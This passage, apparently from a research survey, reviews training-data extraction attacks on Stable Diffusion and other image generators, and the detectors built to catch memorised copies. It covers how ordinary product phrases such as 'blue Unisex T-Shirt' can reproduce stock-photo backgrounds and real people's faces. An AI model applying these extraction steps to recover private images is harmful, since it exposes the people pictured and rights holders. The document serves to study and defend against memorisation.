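| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The total for Stable Diffusion v1 is 153. Webster mentions no exact copies from version 2 in the text, which conflicts with the four in the table.

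The list of 500 released prompts is less reliable than these counts, although many later studies treat all of them as memorised. Kim and No found that some prompts produce copies only with particular seeds, and that others produce images that are badly degraded or unrelated to the intended one. After removing duplicates and mismatched pairs, *From Modes to Memories* (2026) retains 70 captions that reproduce their own image and 24 that reproduce a template. The remaining prompts are also getting harder to check because many LAION links no longer work. *Webster Memorized GT Images*, a public collection of the original images, has only 351 of the 500 for this reason.

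### Templates in models trained on deduplicated data

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short code based on a picture's overall appearance. This method finds repeated copies of a whole photograph but can miss a room that appears hundreds of times with different carpets. Webster counted duplicates of the copied images in LAION-2B and found relatively few for the images behind template copies. The fixed parts of those images probably occur very often, but Webster did not count them separately.

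Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, provide stronger evidence that version 2 learned templates. They recovered source images for 197 of Webster's prompts for this model, mostly photographs from Shaw Floors, a flooring brand, and generated eight pictures from each prompt. Of the 1,576 generated pictures, only 40 had an SSCD score above 0.5 with the image matched to their own caption, but 1,184 scored that high with at least one of the recovered images. An audit that compared each output only with its own caption's image would have missed nearly all of these matches. The largest family consisted of 65 photographs of the same room with different floors.

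The reason version 2 makes so few exact copies is less clear. Somepalli and colleagues found almost no copying in version 2.1 from the groups of duplicates they had identified in LAION, which fits the view that deduplication worked, but they still found memorised images elsewhere in the data. Kim and No instead credit the change in how version 2.1 pads short prompts. Nobody has separated the two effects by retraining the model with only one of the changes. Webster tested version 2 on the 30,000 captions that scored highest on version 1, so the comparison could easily have missed images that only version 2 had memorised.

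The figures for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are even weaker evidence of how much those models memorised, because Webster reused the 500 best prompts from Stable Diffusion v1 instead of running a new attack on each model. On Midjourney, Webster entered about 100 prompts by hand and varied the number of steps until a copy appeared. These results prove that the templates are present in other models, but the low counts do not show that those models are safer. Webster guesses that Midjourney's developers had removed duplicates, because exact copies were scarce.

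OpenJourney and RealisticVision, which other people fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion v1, reproduced many of the training images that the original did. Majhi and Bagchi found a similar overlap in a later RealisticVision model. It reproduced 30 images from a different benchmark strongly enough to pass their statistical test, and 29 of these were among the 36 that passed for Stable Diffusion v1.4.

A looser search for duplicates might remove templates from the training data. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that removes "semantic duplicates", images with similar content that are not identical. They designed it to make training more efficient. Webster suggested using it to remove templates but did not test it.

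### Costs and remaining requirements

Webster estimates that the attack is 2,000 times as efficient as the earlier one, based on the number of network runs per caption. The edge score takes four runs, while the earlier attack generated 500 pictures at 16 runs each, or 8,000 runs. The two rounds of scoring took about 2.1 million runs in total, compared with roughly 2.8 billion for the earlier attack's 175 million pictures.

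This leaves out the 500 full pictures generated for each of the most promising captions, and Webster does not say how many captions that was. Every thousand captions would add eight million runs, almost four times as many as all the scoring. In their comparison of attacks, Yarkoni and colleagues list 500 pictures for each of the 30,000 captions, which would come to 240 million runs. That figure is probably too high, but it would still be less than a tenth of the earlier total.

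The attacker needs as much training data as before. Choosing the captions requires a duplicate search over the whole dataset, and labelling template copies requires a searchable index of its images. Yarkoni and colleagues point out that the duplicate search also limits what the attack can find, because it misses images that share only a region and part of a caption. Webster could find a template only if at least one image in its family had enough duplicates of its own. Yet many of the captions that led to templates are ordinary product descriptions, such as "Anzell Blue/Gray Area Rug by Andover Mills", and an attacker could write similar ones without seeing the training set.

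## Reconstruction from ordinary product phrases

An attack by Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni uses product descriptions that anyone could write. Each prompt joins a few words about a design to a product name, as in "Floral Throw Pillow". *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts*, by Yarkoni and Livni, first described the attack in July 2025. The longer version with Mahmood Sharif, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a count of the results and a comparison with earlier attacks. Yarkoni and colleagues tried 108 product names on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and identified 67 templates. Some of the recovered pictures show real people whom the prompts do not name.

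### One stock photo, many designs

A print-on-demand shop prints a design on a product only after someone orders it, so it usually has no finished product to photograph. Its software pastes each design onto a stock photo of the blank product. A mask marks where the design goes, and blending makes it look like part of the product. According to Yarkoni and Livni, the software can instantly show the same design on other products, from other angles and in other light, and many other websites may reuse the pictures. Yarkoni and colleagues show an archived March 2021 page from the print-on-demand shop Redbubble, on which different "Classic T-Shirts" appear against the same background.

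Listing titles follow a similar pattern. A shop might sell a "Sunflower Unisex T-Shirt" and a "Skull Unisex T-Shirt", whose titles differ only in the name of the design. A training set that includes such listings repeatedly pairs the same product name with the same background. Yarkoni and colleagues call a short product phrase like this a collocation.

The formula for the best possible denoiser shows why the background can come out sharp even if no two listings are identical. Suppose that many listings share a stock photo b, and that listing i adds the design pᵢ. With a mask m that is 0 where the design goes and 1 elsewhere, the picture in listing i is

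yᵢ = m ⊙ b + (1 − m) ⊙ pᵢ

The weights in the average add up to 1, so the best guess at the clean picture is

x̂₀ = m ⊙ b + (1 − m) ⊙ Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Averaging leaves the stock photo unchanged, whatever the weights are, but blends the designs. A prompt that combines the product's name with a new design can therefore reproduce the stock photo with a new print on it. This assumes one stock photo per product. If a product has several, the first guess is a mixture of them, and the later steps usually have to narrow it to one. Real networks only approximate the ideal denoiser, so the formula explains how template copies can arise but not how common they are.

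In earlier fine-tuning experiments, repeating an image did not increase copying if its captions varied. Shop titles vary too, but they all contain the product's name, which may be enough to link them to the background. Somepalli and colleagues had already seen this in 2022, when prompts containing the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" often reproduced the same sofa, whatever painting they asked for.

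Removing duplicates does not solve the problem. Yarkoni and Livni found that an existing list of duplicates in LAION included print-on-demand pictures but missed many variants of the same picture.

They also tested the explanation on a small training set of their own. They photographed a coffee mug in three places in their lab and pasted 18 patterns onto each photograph, which gave 54 pictures. Each caption combined a short description of the pattern with the words "Coffee Mug", a product for which they had found no templates in Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned the model on these pictures using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When they prompted the model with "Coffee Mug" and a pattern, it produced template copies of their photographs.

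The pasted patterns in this first test looked unnatural, which made the pictures easy to memorise. Yarkoni and Livni repeated the experiment with professional stock photos and the kind of blending that shops use. The model produced no exact template copies, but did produce mixtures, slightly altered versions and copies of single objects. This more realistic test supports their explanation less strongly. Real shops may use one stock photo for thousands of designs rather than 18, which could account for the difference, but the experiment does not show this. All the captions contained "Coffee Mug", so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the shared phrase from the effect of the repeated background.

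### From a list of shops to a list of prompts

Yarkoni and Livni needed a list of shops to build their prompts, so they asked ChatGPT for "consumer facing print on demand websites that appear in LAION 5B". A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what a dataset contains, but other ways of choosing shops led to similar lists.

Yarkoni and Livni then looked up snapshots of the shops' websites from March 2021. They chose that date because LAION's image-text pairs come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the latest crawl that went into LAION-5B dates from April 2021. From the snapshots they collected the names of product categories, which gave them about 108 collocations. Some of those that later produced templates are everyday terms, such as "Backpack", "Beach Towel" and "Shower Curtain". Others read more like entries in a shop's menu, such as "Case & Skin for Samsung Galaxy"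 and "Coasters (Set of 4)".

The researchers put six short design descriptions in front of the collocations: "Galaxy", "Floral", "Abstract Art", "I Heart ML", "blue" and "red". They generated between 25 and 50 pictures for each prompt, using different seeds. Changing the description makes a template easier to recognise. Fifty pictures from the prompt "Floral Wall Tapestry" might look alike because they all show floral tapestries. If the same room appears behind both the "Floral" and the "Galaxy" tapestries, it probably comes with the words "Wall Tapestry".

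### Finding the repeated background

The clique search that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues introduced in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) rejects template copies because the varying region makes the pictures look different. Yarkoni and Livni solved this by hiding that region before comparing the pictures. The prompt names the product, so the attacker knows what to hide. They used two ready-made segmentation models, networks that label each pixel with the object it belongs to, one trained to recognise household objects and the other clothing. For "Floral Throw Pillow", the program finds the pillow and removes it from the comparison. Webster had also used masks, but only after retrieving matching images from LAION-2B, whereas Yarkoni and Livni's method needs only the generated pictures.

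The program turns what is left of each picture into a CLIP vector and links two pictures if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.95. Any clique of at least two pictures counts as a suspected template. CLIP similarity is less sensitive to small differences than ℓ2 distance, which helps because copies of a template are not always aligned or complete. One group of shower curtains included slightly zoomed-in versions of the same picture. In a group of wall tapestries, the plant on the right varied while the rest of the room stayed the same.

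This test is much looser than the earlier requirement of 10 matching pictures in 500. It needs only one matching pair among a hundred pictures, which form 4,950 pairs. If unrelated product photos passed the limit only once in a thousand pairs, each collocation would give about five false matches. A high CLIP score is also weak evidence of copying, so a person has to check the candidates the search produces.

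Yarkoni and Livni also looked through the generated pictures for templates the program had missed, since the segmentation models did not always work. They traced the sources with Google Lens, a reverse image search, concentrating on shopping websites. They also compared the generated pictures directly with the photographs in the shops' product categories. Because they had only a handful of websites to search, they could recognise some copied pictures that had no near-duplicate among the outputs and that a clique search therefore could not have found.

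### "blue Unisex T-Shirt" from start to finish

The best-known prompt from this attack is "blue Unisex T-Shirt". An attacker finds the category "Unisex T-Shirt" on an archived shop page and adds "blue" in front of it. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates up to 50 pictures from the prompt. Shops often photograph T-shirts on people, so some of the pictures are likely to show someone wearing one.

The clothing model marks the shirt in each picture, and the program hides it, leaving mainly the person's head and arms and the background. The program compares these masked pictures with each other and with those from the other prompts for the same product, such as "Floral Unisex T-Shirt". If two score above 0.95, the attacker looks at both and decides whether they show the same person in the same pose or just two similar people. The attacker then searches for the original photograph with Google Lens or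 by browsing the T-shirt pages of the shops on the list.

Yarkoni and Livni found that this prompt can produce the face of a real model. In the abstract of the final paper, Yarkoni and colleagues write more cautiously, referring only to "visual content depicting a real individual". In their published list of templates, "Unisex T-Shirt" has one entry of its own and shares another with "Classic T-Shirt". Such links between several phrases and several templates are common, and the researchers call each linked set a template group.

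### Real people in the pictures

Yarkoni and Livni recovered several pictures of people and found the original photographs. In each case the prompt named a product the person had modelled, not the person. The prompt that produced the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz contained her name, so anyone who typed it was asking for a picture of her. Someone who asks for a T-shirt has no reason to expect a real person's face and may not realise that the face is real.

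One of the people had already been named in a 2018 *GQ* article, "The Accidental Model of the Alt-Right", about a model shown in T-shirts on Redbubble. The harm suggested by its title is older than image generators, since a shop's software can put any slogan on a model's shirt. Yarkoni and Livni could not identify any duplicates of this picture among the generated images. They recognised it by comparing the outputs with pictures on the shops' websites, so the automatic search alone would have missed it.

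The copies are often imperfect. Stable Diffusion v1.4 tends to deform faces, and some pictures show only the torso. Yarkoni and Livni argue that a tattoo, a haircut or a pose can still identify someone. This is plausible for a distinctive tattoo but less so for a common haircut. They also matched the pictures by eye and did not test whether others could recognise the people shown.

An attacker cannot use this method to obtain a picture of a chosen person, because the product phrase determines whose photograph comes back. The risk is mainly to people who modelled for a widely used stock photo. These people agreed to appear in a shop's public pictures, but Yarkoni and Livni argue that they may still expect some control over where else their image appears. A generator can put them in new clothes and surroundings. Yarkoni and Livni warn that ways to get around a model's safety rules could make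 this worse, though they did not test any. They published only pictures of people whose original photographs were easy to find online, and made only harmless changes, such as a different shirt colour.

### 67 templates from 11,400 images

The whole study ran on a machine with a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The count for Stable Diffusion v1.4 covers 11,400 generated images. At five seconds each, these would take about 16 hours to generate, while 175 million images would take almost 28 years. Templates appeared for 43 of the 108 collocations that Yarkoni and colleagues tested, or 40%.

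The total of 11,400 images seems too low for the settings the paper describes. Combining all 108 collocations with all six descriptions would produce 16,200 images with the minimum of 25 seeds, and 32,400 with 50. The caption of the comparison table explains the discrepancy, since it gives an average of about 100 images per collocation across seeds and descriptions. The total works out to 106 per collocation, which is enough for about four descriptions with 25 seeds each, or two with 50. Most collocations therefore cannot have received all six descriptions.

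The 40% share depends partly on how many images the researchers generated for each collocation, which varied. Collocations with few images had fewer chances to produce a matching pair, and some of the 65 without a template might have produced one with more seeds. The share also depends on how closely the researchers looked, since they found some templates by eye.

Most of the productive phrases name things for the home, such as rugs, blankets, pillows, wall tapestries and framed prints. The rest are mainly clothing, bags and cases for phones, tablets and laptops. Shops can sell all of these with almost any design on them, which fits the stock-photo explanation. The researchers looked only at product categories, so they cannot tell whether other kinds of templates are just as common.

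In the 2025 version, Yarkoni and Livni found web sources for "many of the duplicated images", but not all, and treated repetition as grounds for suspicion in the others. A repeated background is fairly good evidence of memorisation if it contains several unusual details, but weaker evidence if it is a plain wall. The figure of 67 is best read as the number of templates the researchers identified, not the number of training images they proved the model had copied.

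### A comparison with different units

In their comparison of attacks, Yarkoni and colleagues set these 67 templates beside the finds of the three earlier studies. The attack clearly needs far fewer images than the one by Carlini and colleagues, but the studies count different things:

| Attack | Images generated | What counts as one find | Finds | Finds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 | A generated picture with an SSCD score above 0.5 | About 170 | 1.9% |
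| Carlini and colleagues | 175 million | A training image, copied almost completely | 107 | 0.00006% |
| Webster | Not stated | An exact copy or a template copy | 153 | Unknown |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 11,400 | A template | 67 | 0.6% |

The apparent threefold advantage of Somepalli and colleagues' simple method over the new attack may reflect a difference in counting. Somepalli and colleagues counted generated pictures, so the same training image could contribute several finds, while Yarkoni and colleagues counted each template once, however often it appeared. If 20 out of 100 pictures from one phrase contain the same sofa, as roughly happened with "Canvas Wall Art Print", the first count could give 20 finds and the second would give one. The share of the 11,400 images that copy a template could therefore be much higher than 0.6%.

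Somepalli and colleagues drew captions at random from a set of 12 million and searched only that set for matches. Yarkoni and colleagues chose phrases that they expected to work and could look for sources anywhere on the web. Their higher success rate per phrase partly reflects this choice.

Unlike a complete training image, a template contains only what many pictures have in common, and the print on the T-shirt or pillow may be new. But one template can represent hundreds of listings, and it may include the face of the person who modelled for them. The 67 templates could therefore matter more or less than the 107 nearly complete images, depending on what the attacker or the person in the picture cares about.

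Yarkoni and colleagues' entry for Webster is misleading for another reason. It lists 500 variations for each of 30,000 captions, which would mean 15 million images and a rate of 0.001% per image. But Webster generated full images only for an unstated number of the most promising captions. If there were 1,000 of these, the rate would be about 0.03%, or 30 times as high, so the table cannot show how much more efficient the new attack is than Webster's.

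Counting runs of the network gives a better comparison of computation. The new attack's 11,400 pictures take about 182,000 runs at Webster's cautious estimate of 16 runs per picture, or 570,000 at 50 runs per picture. The higher figure is about a quarter of the 2.1 million runs that Webster needed to score captions, before generating any full pictures. Carlini and colleagues' attack took about 2.8 billion runs at 16 per picture. The new attack therefore used the least computation of the three, but this comparison leaves out the time that people spent looking through the pictures and searching for their sources.

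### What "little to no access" means

Yarkoni and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge in several ways. In their conference slides, they claim "no dataset access", while in the abstract of the final paper they write that the attack requires "little to no access to the training data". On their project page, Yarkoni and Livni write that they reconstructed the images "using benign prompts alone". That is true of the image-generation step, but the full attack also uses knowledge about the training data.

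The attacker never has to search the dataset or read its captions. However, Yarkoni and Livni chose their phrases using the facts that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, that the data came from a web crawl, and that the crawl ended in April 2021. They also built on Webster's discovery that shop pictures produce template copies. An attacker today can read about that discovery, but making it required a search of LAION.

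This knowledge is easy to obtain for Stable Diffusion, and an attacker could partly do without it for other models. Any large collection of web images is likely to contain shop photographs, and phrases such as "Throw Pillow" do not depend on when the web was crawled. Phrases that worked on Stable Diffusion v1.4 also recovered some templates from other models, including Midjourney, whose training data are secret. The attack therefore requires little access, and it requires none only if the attacker relies on what others have already discovered.

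The attack is fully black-box. The attacker sends prompts, receives finished pictures, and then does all the masking and comparison on their own computer. Control over the seed makes the results repeatable but is not essential. Webster's black-box attack required more control, because the attacker had to set the number of denoising steps.

Access to the training data matters most for verification. If the lamp, chair and window in a generated room all match a picture on a shop's website, the model almost certainly learned from some picture with that background. But many listings share the background, so the one Google Lens finds may not have been in the training set. It may also have gone online after the crawl. An archived page from March 2021 is better evidence because it shows that the picture was online before the crawl ended, but it does not show that LAION collected it.

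Yarkoni and Livni go beyond this evidence in their abstract for a July 2025 workshop, where they describe the faces as "included in the training data". For a face traced only through a web search, this is a reasonable inference but not an established fact. *MemBench* (2024), which collects prompts that trigger memorised images, had already traced images this way, using a reverse image search to show that Stable Diffusion reproduces shirts and rugs then on sale.

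The strongest matches in the study come from a separate set of phrases, which Yarkoni and Livni used to compare their method with earlier attacks. They shortened captions from previous studies to the names of the products, reducing "Outshak Hand-Knotted Beige/Blue Area Rug by Shalom Brothers", one of Webster's prompts, to "Area Rug". They then added their own descriptions of a design, as before.

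The researchers traced the outputs of two of these prompts to images in LAION, so they could compare the captions as well as the pictures. They matched the output for "Abstract Art Round Metal Wall Art" to a training image whose caption describes a landscape photograph of a yellow autumn forest. The prompt and the caption share only the words "Round Metal Wall Art". They matched the output for car seat covers with a galaxy print to a training image of covers for horse lovers. These examples support the claim that a product phrase is enough to reproduce a template, and they show that the template was in the training data. But the phrases came from *Finding NeMo*, which had used prompts already known to trigger copies, so the examples do not show what an attacker without such prompts could verify.

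Yarkoni and colleagues acknowledge that working without the training data makes it harder to identify memorised images and attribute them to a source. They rely on manual inspection and their knowledge of online shops, which limits how far the attack can scale. One person can look through 11,400 pictures in a day or two, but not 175 million. The method also requires knowing which part of a picture to hide and where to look for the original. The prompt and the shop's website provide both for a product photograph, but a short phrase would usually provide neither for a news photograph or a private portrait.

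## Templates, blends and altered copies, and whether detectors find them

Product phrases often make Stable Diffusion v1.4 copy a shop's background and change only the print. The same phrases also produce pictures that combine parts of several photographs, replace a lamp in a copied room, or put a T-shirt's background behind a tank top. These pictures are harder to trace to a source than plain copies, and detectors that compare whole images can miss them.

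### Template groups

Many product phrases share templates. In their list of template groups, Yarkoni and colleagues link one phone-case template to several phrases, including "iPhone Wallet", "iPhone Case & Cover" and "Case & Skin for Samsung Galaxy". The last two phrases also produce templates of their own. One T-shirt template appears under nine longer product names, from "Baby T-Shirt" to "Relaxed Fit T-Shirt".

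The phrases in a group don't always share a word. In their conference slides, Yarkoni and colleagues group "Throw Pillow" with "Decorative Cushion" and "Pillow Sham". Shops may have used all three names for the same stock photo, or the text encoder may turn them into similar vectors. If a developer blocked only one of these phrases, users could still get the same template with the others.

Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a similar pattern with full captions. They generated pictures from Webster's 500 prompts and matched each to the most similar of 498 original images. With 20 pictures per prompt, the pictures from a single prompt could match as many as 17 originals.

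The model may not have memorised 17 separate pictures for that prompt. Many of Webster's originals belong to families of nearly identical shop photographs, such as the Shaw Floors rooms. If a generated picture copies only the shared room, small details determine which photograph in the family is the best match. Di and colleagues also conclude that individual pictures combine content from several training images, but their count cannot show this because it gives each picture only one match.

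### Blends and swapped objects

Yarkoni and colleagues use the word "interpolation" for pictures that combine elements of several photographs. In one example, from a prompt ending in "Essential T-Shirt", the generated person has a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. The combined person does not exist, but anyone who knows the tattoo might recognise it.

A blend is difficult to trace because it has no single original. Yarkoni and Livni suspect that some pictures draw on so many sources that current methods could not identify them all. This is hard to test because the more sources a blend has, and the less it takes from each, the harder it is to distinguish from a new picture that merely reflects what the model has learned.

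In a perturbation, the layout stays the same but a similar object replaces the original, such as a different lamp on the same table. The CLIP similarity between the two pictures remains high. Their ℓ2 distance increases, but they are still much closer than two unrelated pictures.

Yarkoni and Livni offer two possible explanations. Small differences in the starting noise may cause small differences in the finished picture. Or the layout of a memorised picture may be settled after the first denoising step, as Webster observed, so that later steps can change only details. A simpler possibility is that a shop photographed the room once with each lamp, and each picture copies a different original.

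At least two of these effects had been discussed before, although Yarkoni and Livni believed that none had. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues described how Stable Diffusion pieces together foreground and background objects that it has memorised, which corresponds to interpolation. They also noticed that a recalled object can be equivalent in meaning to the original without matching it pixel by pixel, which is close to perturbation. Yarkoni and Livni add the finding that short, ordinary prompts are enough to produce both effects.

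### Leakage and the coffee-mug experiment

Leakage means that a template linked to one product appears behind another. Yarkoni and Livni suspect leakage in a picture generated from the prompt "Abstract Art Tank Top". The person is wearing a tank top, but the background is the same one that the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" produces. They found a source for the T-shirt picture but none for the tank top picture.

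A missing source is weak evidence, because shops do reuse backgrounds. "Galaxy Wall Tapestry" and "Galaxy Canvas Wall Art Print" also produce the same room, and Yarkoni and Livni found shop pictures of both products in it, so the model had learned the room with both product names. A shop may also once have sold a tank top pictured with the T-shirt background.

To test for leakage, Yarkoni and Livni needed a training set in which they knew every picture and caption. They reused the 54 coffee-mug pictures from the test of their explanation of template copying.

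They had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of a model. LoRA leaves them as they are and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. B could then be 768 × 4 and A could be 4 × 768, leaving only 6,144 numbers to train. A correction of this size can still store a good deal about 54 similar pictures.

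Yarkoni and Livni report leakage in the first version of the experiment, which used crudely pasted patterns. They do not list leakage among the effects they saw in the second, more realistic version.

To look for leakage, they asked the fine-tuned model for products that did not appear in its captions. These included "Tea Cup", which is close in meaning to "Coffee Mug", and "T-Shirt", which is not. They single out the tea cup pictures as evidence. The backgrounds of these pictures all either blended the mug templates or had similar colours and textures. The cups were new, with different shapes from the mugs, and were shown from above, an angle that none of the mug photographs had.

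The experiment shows that a background learned with one product name can affect pictures of another product. The researchers made the fine-tuning set themselves, so an overlooked tea-cup listing cannot explain this. A similar colour or texture is much weaker evidence than a copied room. Pictures of tea cups from the model before fine-tuning would be a useful comparison, because many photographs of cups have similar tables and walls.

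The extent of leakage is still unclear. A model fine-tuned only on mugs may give all its pictures some of the same look, whereas in web-scale training the mugs are mixed with an enormous number of other pictures. The experiment also cannot resolve the tank top case, because the missing shop picture may still exist.

### What people recognise as a copy

Yarkoni and colleagues tested how much a picture can be altered before people stop seeing it as a copy, in a user study with 70 volunteers and 56 pairs of images. Each volunteer answered 18 or 19 questions, so a pair received at most about 23 answers on average. The study also included control images, which provide a baseline because unrelated product photographs can look alike too.

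The paper charts the results but gives no percentages in the text. With 23 answers per pair, the margin of error for each pair is about 20 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

The participants were volunteers, who may be more interested in AI images, or better at comparing them, than most users. They also saw images in pairs, whereas someone who types "blue Unisex T-Shirt" sees only the generated picture. The study can therefore help show whether the matches convince people other than the researchers, but not whether users would notice a copy on their own.

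### Why whole-image scores miss copied parts

A score for the whole picture mixes the copied part with everything around it. Suppose a template covers 70% of a picture and is copied exactly, while the print in the remaining 30% differs from the original by 0.4. The ℓ2 distance for the whole picture is √(0.3 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.22, which is above the limit of 0.15 that Carlini and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion, so the picture does not count as a copy.

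The problem is worse for a small detail. If a copied tattoo covers 2% of a picture and the rest differs by 0.3, the distance is 0.297 instead of 0.300, and no threshold could reliably pick up such a small difference. Blends are even harder to match because each original accounts for only part of the picture.

Changes outside the copied part can lower the SSCD score too. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show generated pictures that copy the same region of a training image but score on different sides of the usual 0.5 cut-off. They compared SSCD with their own labels using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are copies) and recall (the share of copies that are flagged). SSCD's F1 score was a perfect 1.000 on copies of whole images and 0.940 on partial copies.

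That gap is fairly small, and the cut-off may cause much of the trouble. Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 generated pictures by hand and tested how well SSCD separated template copies from pictures that copied nothing. With the usual cut-offs, its accuracy was 66%. Yet a randomly chosen template copy scored higher than a randomly chosen non-copy 99% of the time. With a better cut-off, SSCD could have found 99% of the template copies with a 1% false-alarm rate.

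Both studies used Webster's prompts, whose templates often fill most of the picture, and both had the original images to compare against. So their results are not evidence that SSCD would find a copied tattoo, or a template whose source nobody has collected.

### Comparing foreground and background separately

Di and colleagues address this problem with FB-Mem (Foreground Background Memorization), which uses a segmentation model to divide both the generated picture and a training image into foreground and background. It then calculates separate similarity scores for the whole pictures, the foregrounds and the backgrounds.

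If the score for the whole pictures reaches the threshold, FB-Mem classifies the output as a verbatim copy. Otherwise, it checks the foreground, then the background, and assigns the label for the first score that reaches the threshold. If none does, it classifies the output as not memorised. Segmentation can fail on poor pictures, so if the foreground covers at most 3% or at least 97% of the generated picture, FB-Mem compares the whole generated picture with the relevant part of the training image.

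Di and colleagues computed the scores with MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at corresponding places in two pictures and repeats part of the comparison at lower resolutions. In their test on the hand-labelled pictures, MS-SSIM distinguished verbatim copies from template copies with 91% accuracy, against 83% for SSCD. It distinguished template copies from non-copies with 65% accuracy, against 66% for SSCD. The test compared whole pictures, so it supports the choice of MS-SSIM more than the division into foreground and background.

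MS-SSIM was also faster, taking 24 seconds to compare one generated picture with 500 originals, while SSCD took more than five minutes. An auditor could narrow this gap by computing the SSCD vectors of the originals once and storing them.

Dividing an image into foreground and background suits some product templates better than others. In a picture of a throw pillow, the pillow with its new print is the foreground, and FB-Mem can detect the copied room behind it. In a picture of a person wearing a T-shirt, the person and the shirt may both belong to the foreground. A new print then lowers the foreground score, and FB-Mem could miss an exact copy of the face, which is the most important part to detect.

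Di and colleagues also treat foreground copies as more harmful than background copies. When rating methods for removing memorised images, they give 1.5 points for turning a foreground copy into a new picture and 0.5 for doing the same to a background copy. This makes sense if the background is a common colour scheme, but less sense for a copyrighted photograph of a room.

FB-Mem needs the original images for comparison. It can measure how much a model copies from a known collection but cannot discover templates missing from that collection.

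### Bright-ending attention

Chen and colleagues developed a detector that requires no original images. It uses cross-attention, the part of the denoising network that connects the prompt to the picture. For each patch of the picture, the network calculates how strongly to draw on each of the 77 text vectors:

aₚⱼ = exp(qₚ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qₚ · kₗ / √d)

Here qₚ is a vector of length d computed from patch p, and kⱼ is one computed from text position j. The weights for each patch add up to 1. Arranging the weights for one text position by patch gives a map of where in the picture that position has the most influence.

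Chen and colleagues examined the attention map for the prompt's end marker at the last denoising step. The map is usually dark apart from fine edges and scattered points, which they interpret as the network only refining details by then. For memorised pictures, they found bright areas where the output copied a training image, and called this a bright ending. This fits Kim and No's finding that the end marker and its repetitions carry most of the information that triggers copies.

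They used the map as a mask m to improve an existing detector by Wen and colleagues, which measures how much the prompt changes the predicted noise. The combined score is

LD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖(ε_θ(xₜ, e_p) − ε_θ(xₜ, e_∅)) ⊙ m‖ / mean(m)

where e_p is the encoded prompt, e_∅ is an empty prompt and T is the number of steps over which the score takes the average. The mask gives more weight to areas that look memorised, and dividing by its mean makes different pictures comparable.

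Chen and colleagues tested this on 300 of Webster's prompts and on ordinary prompts from several collections, with 16 pictures per prompt. When they averaged over all 50 steps and allowed 1% false alarms, the combined score detected 93% of partial copies, while the older score detected 56%. With only the first 10 steps, the older score detected 95%, and adding the mask raised this to 99%, so most of the detector's strength came from the older score. The mask also requires white-box access, since an outsider cannot see the attention maps.

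Yarkoni and colleagues tested bright-ending detection on templates from product phrases, and it performed far worse. It found 72% of the copies (recall 0.722), but only 52% of the cases it flagged were copies (precision 0.520). Its accuracy was 0.595.

These figures imply that the detector also flagged about half of the non-copies. For instance, a test with 18 copies and 24 non-copies gives exactly these results if the detector catches 13 of the copies and wrongly flags 12 of the non-copies. Answering "not a copy" every time would be 57% accurate, almost as accurate as the detector.

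### Where the bright areas come from

A likely reason for this failure is that the bright-ending map often marks areas the model did not copy. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) found this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by comparing detectors with Webster's masks of the copied regions in template copies. The map's overlap with the true region, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.75. Marking the entire picture as copied would have scored 0.56.

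The bright-ending map did much better on version 2.1, with an overlap of 0.93. Kim and Lee point out that about 85% of the memorised prompts for this version begin with "Shaw Floors" and often produce rooms with plain floors. The map works well when the new part of a picture is simple, but it tends to highlight complex shapes and textures whether or not they are copied. Kim and Lee connect this to earlier work that found the end marker's attention was high in the foreground and low in the background.

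In product pictures, the new part is usually a print on a foreground object, and a floral or galaxy pattern is more complex than a plain floor. The map could therefore highlight the new print and overlook the copied wall behind it. This would explain the poor results on product phrases, although Kim and Lee did not test any.

Their own method looks for parts of the picture that have little freedom to vary. Let hᵢ be the curvature at position i, which measures how sharply the model's log-probability bends when the value there changes. The remaining uncertainty about the clean value at that position is

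Var(x₀,ᵢ | xₜ) = ((1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ) · (1 − (1 − ᾱₜ) · hᵢ)

As the curvature grows, the variance shrinks. When (1 − ᾱₜ) · hᵢ reaches 1, only one value is possible given the noisy picture. In a template copy, we would expect this in the fixed background but not in the print.

High curvature alone is not enough, because some areas are naturally rigid. If a prompt asks for a black background, those pixels have to be black in every picture. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature that the same model has without a prompt:

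Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

Subtracting the curvature without the prompt from the curvature with it leaves the extra rigidity that comes with the prompt. Raw curvature had an overlap of only 0.59 with the true region in version 1.4, barely better than marking the whole picture, while the difference in curvature reached 0.90. A version that needs less computation reached 0.83. It squares the difference between the model's outputs with and without the prompt at each position. This is the same signal that Wen and colleagues' detector uses, but the method keeps a separate value for each part of the picture.

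Kim and Lee also tested the maps as detectors by averaging each one into a single score. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the bright-ending map alone found 39% of memorised prompts on version 1.4, and the difference in curvature found 98%. This is a large improvement, but the test again used Webster's prompts, and the method needs access to the model's internals. It is not yet known whether it works as well when the prompt is a short product name and the template may vary from seed to seed.

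### Preventing copies

A detector can also trigger a defence. When the score is too high, Chen and colleagues' software adjusts the encoded prompt until the score falls below a set limit. This changes the vectors that reach the denoising network but not the user's words. In their tests on partial copies, this reduced similarity to the originals about twice as much as the same defence without the mask, and it weakened the match between pictures and prompts less than half as much.

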